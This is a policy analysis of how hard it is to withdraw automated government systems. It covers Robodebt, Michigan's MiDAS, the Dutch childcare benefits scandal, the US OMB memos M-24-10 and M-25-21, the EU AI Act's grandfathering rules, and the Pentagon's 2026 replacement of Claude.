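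The agency had evidence of trouble in its own appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS started. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21 per cent of the time. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that figure does not prove that four-fifths of all the agency's decisions were wrong. Still, losing most of these appeals gave the agency good reason to check a sample of its decisions.

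Claimants sued in 2015. That autumn, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The later settlement covers automatic findings made over 23 months, from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015. No single early warning in Michigan can be dated as clearly as the Australian legal advice. The agency stopped the automatic findings about four months after the backlog peaked, but appeals had been accumulating for much longer. Michigan withdrew only the unattended fraud decisions and kept the rest of MiDAS, so the rollback was partial.

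InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state admitted its fraud findings were wrong 93 per cent of the time when no human reviewed them. It also reports that the state had so far confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false. This larger group included cases that employees had reviewed, and the state was still working through it. Later accounts, including the AI Incident Database's, say the system accused about 40,000 people.

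A federal lawsuit ended with the agency agreeing to review old cases and reverse them where necessary. The main class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went on for years because the state disputed whether claimants could recover damages. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled for the claimants that summer, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped.

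*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, each of whom would get back more than the agency had taken. Only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 qualified, which excluded most of the 40,000. Many of those excluded could still get a refund through the agency's own reviews.

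### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a trained model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials examined the ones that scored highest. In 2020 the country's data protection regulator found that the authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in choosing whom to check. Much of the damage came afterwards, when officials often demanded repayment of a whole year's benefit over a minor error. The courts allowed this for years. Some of the families had come under suspicion through fraud investigations unrelated to the model.

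The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of families in 2017. The authority had stopped using the model by the end of 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Switching off the model was a tiny part of the cost of undoing the harm. Compensation was still unfinished in 2025. After paying each wronged parent €30,000, officials had to work out what each family had lost in income, housing and health.

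### Why complaints did not work as feedback

Thierer's case for deploying first depends on people learning from mistakes. In Australia the mistakes came to light within about three months of the full rollout, by which time the press had reported many debts that recipients could show to be wrong. The department also discovered faults that better testing would have caught. The online system sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it could count the same job twice if it failed to match an employer's name. Nobody had tested the screens on users. The department fixed some of these problems, and in 2017 it added a manual step before any averaging. But in later versions of the scheme it still used averaging for 52 to 66 per cent of debts.

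Robodebt put the burden of proof on the recipient. If someone had moved house and never saw the letter, the department recorded a debt and counted it towards its savings, so failing to reach more people looked like success. People who wanted to object often could not tell what to dispute, because the notices did not explain the calculation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that officials refused to review some debts without payslips or bank statements.

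The department had no good measure of accuracy either. It announced that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. Neither figure showed how many of the debts were correct.

Successful complaints changed only one case at a time, and nobody had to fix the rule that produced the errors. When the tribunal ruled against averaging, the department dealt with the individual debt and did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not rely on them. The department recalculated Masterton's debt soon after she went to court, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. In Michigan, an attorney complained to FOX 17 about travelling to hearings with claimants who had taken time off work, only to have the case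 dismissed.

Officials had a financial reason to leave the rule alone, because the Australian government had already put the savings in its budget. The Commission concluded that "it was never an option to stop". The government resembled the office in the earlier example that counts only its own costs. Even the budget figures should eventually have led officials to change course, but they had promised the savings to ministers and were afraid to deliver bad news.

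Officials also kept unwelcome advice from people who might have acted on it. In 2017 the head of the Department of Human Services decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver its nearly finished report on the scheme's deficiencies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry that January. Officials at the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice, then falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since the advice was given. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules complied with the law, and ministers quoted the report against their critics for two years.

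### Whether a gate would have stopped them

Defenders of deploying first can fairly reply that Robodebt was a failure of law and honesty, and that the order of rollout had little to do with it. Australia already had a gate, because Cabinet had to approve the scheme. The form included a question about whether the proposal needed new legislation, and officials answered that it did not. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Officials willing to mislead others like this could probably also have got an AI impact assessment approved.

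This is a good argument against gates that depend on an agency's description of its own system, but a much weaker one against a gate that requires an independent tester to run the system on old cases. The comparison of averaged and manual debts was such a test, and the method failed it, but no rule required the department to disclose the result or to stop because of it. In Michigan the test would have been even easier. If 93 per cent of unreviewed findings were false, a random sample of twenty would contain about nineteen false ones on average. The agency could have checked a sample that size in an afternoon, before it seized anyone's wages.

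A gate would have cost money, because some recipients had been overpaid and benefit fraud does occur. Bridge Michigan notes that the same Michigan agency later paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the Covid-19 pandemic. For Robodebt, though, a year's delay would have lost only about $100 million, even if all of the $406 million in savings had come in its four main years. That is less than a fifth of what the scheme lost overall. These are two notorious failures, and only studies of many cancelled systems can show how typical they are.

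Most of the safeguards came after the damage was done. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that departments attach any legal advice on the need for legislation to new Cabinet proposals, that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal publish important decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that those on the budget process and the Ombudsman are now in force. On automation, the Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. In April 2016, months after the Michigan agency had promised human checks, the state's Auditor General found that it still needed to explain its accusations better to the people it accused. The United States and the European Union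 have since written more general rules for government AI, some of which apply to systems already in use.

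## Government rules applied to AI already in use

Public bodies and companies had been using consequential AI systems for years before the United States and the European Union wrote general rules for them. The US government applied a gate retroactively, telling its agencies to bring systems already in use up to a minimum standard by a fixed date or switch them off. The EU exempted most existing systems from its new duties unless their design changes significantly.

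Neither set of rules would have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. The current US definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act does the same. An agency can therefore still automate a faulty formula without meeting either set of conditions. The Dutch childcare model was trained on data, so both definitions would probably include it.

### The American gate

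In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo known as M-24-10. The memo gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply a list of minimum practices to any AI that affected people's rights or safety. After that date, they had to stop using any such system that did not comply until it did. An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year.

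The Trump administration replaced the memo on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It begins with instructions to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, but it keeps most of the earlier memo's conditions for using AI. Agencies had 365 days to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI, and they had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not meet them. The new deadline, 3 April 2026, was 16 months after the old one.

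AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. OMB lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the decision, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who may keep a benefit and detecting fraud against public services. If the benefits office in the earlier example were federal, its fraud-flagging tool would probably count as high-impact. The office's director could still argue that a flag only starts an inquiry and that any refusal rests on what the caseworker finds.

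For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects. While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and maintain suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to get human review and to appeal, and users and the public should be able to comment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk.

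The two memos differ most in how firmly they state these duties and in who may set them aside.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for existing systems | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Testing | Results should show that the benefits will appear and the risks are under control, or the agency should not use the AI | The agency must test the AI and plan how to reduce its risks |
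| Pilots | Encouraged as the last stage of testing | Exempt from the minimum practices, on conditions |
| Who may rule that a presumed high-risk use does not qualify | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | The impact assessment must cover effects on civil rights |
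| Public notice | A minimum practice | Not a minimum practice |

For a system already in service, "pre-deployment testing" can only prevent further harm. Neither memo sets a pass mark, such as a maximum rate of wrong refusals. The agency designs the test, decides what result is good enough and approves its own system. OMB also encourages agencies to let the official accountable for a programme's results accept its risks. That official knows the work best, but may also have promised the savings, as officials had in Australia.

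### Pilots, waivers and reclassification

An agency may run a pilot without the minimum practices if it limits the pilot's scale and duration and its chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where it can and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, says this exemption is new in the 2025 memo.

The worked example supports such an exemption, but only for a pilot that is small, informative and followed by a decision. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot and doesn't specify what an agency must learn before moving beyond the pilot.

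Chief AI officers can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system if they find that following it would raise the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". They must then tell OMB within 30 days, renew the waiver every year and publish a summary of it. The grounds for a waiver are worded identically in both memos, although Langevin considers the newer standard more permissive.

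The rules on who decides which systems count have loosened more clearly. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could remove a system from a presumed category, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 memo another official can make that decision, and the agency sends it to OMB on request. Agencies should also publish a summary of these decisions, but removing a system from the category now involves less scrutiny than waiving one requirement for a system that stays in it.

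### What agencies did by April 2026

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and published its findings shortly after the deadline in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives the main results.

| Agency | Action |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
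| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| State | Retired one use that had been a pilot, and gave no information on appeals for two others |
| NASA | Kept one high-impact use without a completed independent review |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one use, and had not met every requirement for another |
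| General Services Administration | Said it had ended nothing, and published an inventory without risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not reply or publish an updated inventory |

The best evidence that the gate had some effect comes from Veterans Affairs, which took four of its roughly 94 deployed systems out of service. FedScoop gives no reason for the four withdrawals, which may have followed bad test results or merely unfinished assessments. The only other agency with a reported number is the State Department, whose spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing. So few withdrawals could mean that most federal systems were sound or that agencies kept unsound ones running, and outsiders can't tell which without published test results.

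Energy reclassified Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, general office tools used at a national laboratory, and the EPA reclassified a records management system. These decisions may well have been correct, since a program that helps staff draft and file documents is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. They also relieved both agencies of the duty to test the systems just as that duty took effect.

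A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring plan as in progress and the independent review as unfinished. Under the memo, NASA should have stopped using the system or waived those practices.

Justice and Homeland Security matter most among the agencies that published nothing new, because together they account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact AI uses, or 38 per cent. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and search for a biometric match. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept this as an excuse because officials had known the deadline for a year. Either department may have done the work without publishing it, but the people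 its agents photograph cannot check whether it did.

They also have little power to enforce the deadline. M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant system after the deadline, and it states that it creates no rights for the public. A person harmed by an untested system would have to rely on another law.

### What the federal inventory contains

Agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and OMB combines the lists. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from OMB's file. Of the total, 1,040 are deployed, 440 are pilots and 1,479 are in development or acquisition. Most of the rest are retired or have no stage recorded. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The total was nearly 70 per cent higher than the year before,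 though some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in what it was doing, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Agencies seem to apply the high-impact label very differently. Veterans Affairs gave it to 215 of its 367 uses, while Health and Human Services (HHS) gave it to 2 of its 447. GovExec (2026) reports that HHS had the most active uses of any agency, up from 271 in 2024. Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, while HHS mostly funds, studies and regulates. Even so, HHS listed 89 uses that support health and medical services, and it seems unlikely that only two of its systems were a principal basis for a significant decision.

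Agencies have ruled that a further 110 uses are not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use, and one of them, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was for a document search tool that the Energy Department had already classed as not high-impact. Many of the 110 rulings may be right, but many rulings and few waivers is also what one would expect if officials prefer the exemption that attracts the least attention.

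Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) traced more than 1,000 uses from the 2024 inventory to the next one. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the change by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

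M-24-10 already included that test in 2024, covering AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision. But according to Brookings, agencies that year also had to report AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which covered more systems. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that the narrower wording makes little technical sense, since high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thinks it is much easier to establish whether a system is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Her version would cover more harmless tools, which agencies would have to spend time assessing. It would also settle the argument about the benefits office, whose flags are clearly part of the decision.

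### Completed forms and tested systems

Veterans Affairs completed nine fields for each of its 90 systems to answer the questions in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Most are multiple-choice questions about whether the agency has conducted testing, completed an impact assessment, obtained an independent review and set up an appeal process. Only one, about the system's potential impacts, requires a written answer. The questions do not cover what the tests found, how often the system is wrong or whether the agency changed anything as a result.

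A completed form still has some use because it commits the agency to a statement that an auditor can check, and it may prompt officials to notice that nobody has arranged a review. But some of these systems help doctors examine breasts and review colonoscopies, and a "yes" to the question about testing doesn't show how many tumours a system misses. Friedler noted that the Veterans Affairs entries for 2025 gave less detail about protecting veterans than those for 2024, though the department may have kept the same protections and published less about them.

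Twelve days after the deadline, Brookings reported that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. For each safeguard, AI Analytics counts about seven in ten high-impact uses with no answer. This overstates the problem because agencies had to answer only for systems in full deployment. Both figures also date quickly because agencies keep revising their lists. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, has files dated February, April and May.

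Of the 127 agency answers on pre-deployment testing that AI Analytics counts, 45 report that testing is established and 82 that it is in progress. Only deployed systems needed an entry, so most of the 82 were presumably already making or shaping decisions before their pre-deployment testing was finished. Of the 128 answers on appeals, 16 report that a process is established, 78 that one is in progress and 34 that the requirement is not applicable.

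The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had the opposite problem, checks without records. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the inspector general who oversees the agency. Staff told the inspector general that they had checked the quality of the data behind the agency's AI, but only one of the five cases examined had documents describing the testing. Managers accepted that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made better records a priority.

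Even if someone ran a test, without the document the next analyst cannot repeat it when the data change, and a taxpayer who disputes a result cannot find out what the agency knew. The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI "as of November 2026", seven months after the deadline. In September it was therefore apparently still running high-impact systems without finished assessments, although the memo by then required it to have the assessments or stop using the systems.

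### Too few people to check the systems

Agencies that must test and monitor AI often lack people who can do it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. The IRS had no workforce plan to fill the gap, and its inventory of AI was incomplete.

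An incomplete inventory undermines the gate, because nobody will assess a system that is not on the list. The Small Business Administration told OMB that it had no high-impact AI uses, but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* reports that auditors found gaps in what the agency disclosed. The agency may in fact have no high-impact uses, but its report is weak evidence of that.

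M-25-21 applies to the Defense Department's AI outside national security systems, but the department does not have to publish an inventory of individual uses. By its own count, it had 378 uses in February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department, describes a central office that sets policy on responsible AI while the military services and defence agencies carry it out. The department's 2022 plan divided that work into 64 lines of effort. GAO found that the central office had problems with staffing and collaboration. It recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define members' roles in its responsible AI forum and how often the forum should meet. The forum still lacks agreed roles and a meeting schedule four years after the plan, so it is unlikely to stop many deployments.

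The department's leaders have meanwhile asked for faster AI adoption. In August 2025 they moved the central office down a level, so that it reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. A strategy issued in January 2026 set new timelines for AI and called for models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military use, which is relevant to the Pentagon's change of AI supplier that year. GAO notes that the department originally intended responsible AI to speed up adoption, because soldiers who trust a system will use it sooner. That reasoning depends on someone having time to check whether the system is trustworthy.

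Small civilian agencies have an even harder task. Langevin's example is the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, which was still writing its waiver procedure when it published its compliance plan. Some chief AI officers have their own technical staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated duties. Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies, so weak compliance predates the current memo.

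An understaffed agency is likely to end up with something like the weak test in the worked example. A later deadline would help only if the agency used the time to hire, but Brookings counts just 160 federal listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. This includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must manage the risks, document how it works, design it for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements). Depending on the case, the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment.

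Article 111 of the Act governs systems already on the market. In the version adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties apply to a system introduced before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. An employer that bought a CV-screening tool in 2025 could use it indefinitely without the tool meeting those duties.

The rules are stricter for public authorities. High-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, and AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, asylum and policing have until the end of 2030. A trained model already in use to select benefit claimants for investigation must therefore comply, but its deadline is six years after the Act took effect. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring also apply to systems already in use.

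In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days before most of the duties were due to apply. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The first delay is 16 months, the same as the American one. The European Commission had argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Its proposal also moved the cut-off in Article 111 to match the new dates, so that the exemption would also cover systems introduced during the delay.

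This kind of exemption rewards early deployment. Suppose two firms sell similar CV-screening tools and would each have to spend €300,000 to meet the Act's requirements. If the cut-off is 2 December 2027, a firm that launches in November pays nothing until it redesigns the tool, while a firm that launches in January must pay before its first sale. The earlier firm saves this money whether its tool is good or bad. If it is behind schedule, the cheapest way to meet the date may be to cut its own testing short.

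The exemption also discourages improvement. If the November firm finds that its tool marks down older applicants, it might have to retrain the model on different data. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, the firm would have to pay the full €300,000, so it may choose a minor patch or leave the fault alone. A small correction would probably not trigger the duties, so the problem is greatest for the faults that most need a redesign.

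Other pressures discourage firms from rushing to launch. Data protection and discrimination law apply to the November firm from its first day, and large customers may still insist on a tool that meets the Act. A public authority would be unwise to buy a system it might have to replace in 2030. Firms selling to private buyers who do not ask about compliance have the most to gain from the exemption.

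The legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that they wanted legal certainty, time for companies to adapt and no disruption to the market, including for people who depend on systems already in use. These are arguments about reversal cost. A company that bought a lawful product would otherwise have to replace it because of a later rule, and thousands of companies might have to do so in the same month. The legislators justified treating public authorities more strictly on the grounds that they are accountable to the public.

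This defence is reasonable for a system that works well and would be expensive to replace, but the exemption does not depend on how well a system works. The EU could have required something cheaper than full compliance, such as a test on past cases, and exempted only the systems that passed. The test would have cost providers some money and taken regulators some time, but it would have helped identify which existing tools were worth keeping.

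Deploying early gives an American agency more time to comply, but no permanent exemption. An agency that put a high-impact system into service in May 2025 had up to eleven months before it had to comply or stop. By then it might have signed a long contract and reassigned the staff who used to do the work. OMB advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in, but does not require such terms. An agency locked in by April 2026 could still keep the system running if an official stated in writing that the system was not the principal basis for any decision.

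## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Pentagon staff six months to stop using Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, and they took about seven. They had less leeway than civilian agencies, which could often find grounds for keeping a noncompliant AI system. Large institutions rarely withdraw a widely used AI model against a public deadline, so the episode is some of the best available evidence of how hard it is to reverse an AI rollout.

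### From contract to deadline

Claude reached the department's classified networks through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to the military. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* dates Claude's approval to late 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract. The military quickly came to depend on Claude for planning, analysis and handling classified material, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks.

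Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. That month US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether they had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, saw it as a warning that the software might fail or refuse a request in the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael raised this with Hegseth and that the leadership was shocked to find it had no alternative supplier.

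Anthropic rejected the new terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand its services over to another provider, as Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported.

Accounts of the designation give different dates because it came in several steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, made the formal determination on 3 March and notified Anthropic on 4 March. Toropin (2026) reported the Pentagon's public statement of 5 March, which put the designation into effect immediately. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

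Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) cover the early months of the removal. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) describes the situation just after the deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Progress |
|---|---|---|
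| 17 March | 11 | The department's AI chief says it will take over a month just to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran |
| 8 June | 94 | The department is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems |
| 2 September | 180 | The deadline passes |
| 10 September | 188 | Michael says that about 90 per cent has moved and the rest will follow by the end of the month |
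| 5 October | 213 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

*El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at just over a month and says that nobody has explained it. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, puts it at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. The first figure is more accurate, because the planned date was the end of August, five weeks before the report.

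### What the department had to undo

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model in place of Claude is simple, and the magazine estimates that the swap takes minutes. Rebuilding what staff and contractors had added around Claude took longer.

The largest known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Prompts tuned to one model often work less well with another, and a source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the department, developers faced losing the agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. One official said some staff had gone back to querying datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

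Replacements also needed security approval. One contractor expected recertification to take months, and Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The whole department finished in about seven months, so either these estimates were too high for most of its systems or officials sped up the process.

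Vincent calls the migration fast-tracked but does not describe the checks that the new models passed. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's public announcement of the blacklisting. The deadline for removing Claude pressured reviewers to approve other models quickly, while the department's central AI office had staffing problems that GAO later described. Fast approval may have been safe, but it is a drawback of withdrawal that budgets do not record.

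Staff also had to relearn how far to trust the AI model they used. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. Experienced users knew which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. A count of systems moved, such as Michael's 90 per cent, does not measure whether staff have adjusted.

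Kahn told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that could act on its own, in tightly controlled places on top of existing software and with no connection to weapons. Removing a model that operated equipment by itself would probably take longer.

### Users who expected the order to be reversed

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between switching suppliers quickly and dismantling their Claude systems in a way that would let them return to Claude later.

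Their reasoning resembles the economic argument for waiting. A dismantled workflow is expensive to rebuild, and a settlement would have made dismantling it unnecessary. They also had reason to doubt that the order would last. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after declaring it a risk. On 3 September, the day after the deadline, a senior Pentagon official still had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

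When someone built a workflow on Claude in April, someone else had to replace it in August. The work of removing Claude therefore kept growing after the department had decided to remove it. An institution can limit this by banning new work on a system as soon as it decides to withdraw it, even if existing work will continue for months. No published account estimates how much of the five-week overrun came from users' delay and how much from technical work.

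### Conflicting accounts of the result

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that all work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved off Claude "months ago". 정's summary of the BBC's report lists Maven among the systems that had contained Claude but gives no date for its removal. If Michael was right, the systems that delayed the removal were elsewhere in the department. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in reporting a smooth exit, so a record of when each system stopped using Claude would be better evidence.

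Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Earlier in the year, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The complaints need as much caution as the praise, because people tend to prefer a tool they have built their work around. The suppliers had also released newer models between the two accounts. A fair comparison would require testing the old and new models on the same military tasks.

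Another official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. But the official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, so the loss of Claude does not explain the whole gap.

Michael admitted that relying on a single model was a mistake. He argued that any supplier could have fallen behind its competitors, even without a dispute. The department has since brought in several, a change in practice that came from experience in use, as advocates of deploying first would predict. This will make it easier to leave a supplier only if staff can move their work between models. If staff built ten workflows for ChatGPT and ten for Grok, they would still have to rebuild ten if either company left.

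### A change of supplier

The Pentagon removed Claude over contract terms and had found no safety failure, so the case offers no evidence about whether an institution would notice a fault in a model or act on it. Hegseth had the authority to order the removal, and rival companies were eager to supply replacements. Judges disagreed about the wider blacklist, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that even the ruling against the blacklist left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) covers the ruling in the Pentagon's favour.

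A slow withdrawal matters more when a tool is being removed because it does harm. In the worked example of the benefits office, withdrawal was immediate. If it took half of the second period, a bad tool would do another 10 units of harm. With a 30 per cent chance of a bad tool, the expected total for deploying at once would fall from 8 to 5, even if withdrawal cost no money. A perfect test would still be worth 7. The Pentagon could tolerate a seven-month exit because most of its staff thought Claude worked. If Claude had been misidentifying targets, officials would have had to choose between months of further errors and an abrupt shutdown with no replacement ready.

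The department also kept using AI, replacing one language model with others that do similar work, so the case shows how difficult it is to change supplier. The staff who returned to Excel provide only limited evidence of how difficult it would be to do without AI. An office that gave up its fraud-flagging tool would need no new security approval, but it might have to hire and train a dozen caseworkers. Seven months is therefore a poor estimate of how long it would take to give up AI, and could be too high or too low.

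Civilian agencies did not follow the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that these agencies' use of Claude grew about 20-fold in a year, despite Trump's instruction in February.

### Low prices and later exit costs

Many of those agencies had paid almost nothing to start. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, announced that all three branches could have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT cost an agency the same, while Google's Gemini cost 47 cents and Grok 42 cents. These low prices don't explain the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, because Anthropic's $200 million defence contract was a separate arrangement, but they could make other agencies just as dependent.

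ProPublica has investigated an earlier offer of this kind, which Microsoft made in 2021 after a series of cyberattacks on the government. The company promised $150 million in technical services and free security upgrades for up to a year. Its salespeople had tried for years to sell agencies the licence that included these features, at a retail price nearly 60 per cent higher. Some agencies, including the Defense Department, had refused because of the cost.

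An earlier free trial of a single security tool had attracted little interest, so this time Microsoft also sent consultants to install the free products and train staff. This was meant to make the upgrades part of daily work, and it did. Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to drop competitors' products as redundant. By the end of the trial, an agency that wanted to leave would have had to retrain its staff and buy back the products it had dropped. The Defense Department and many civilian agencies began paying for the upgrades.

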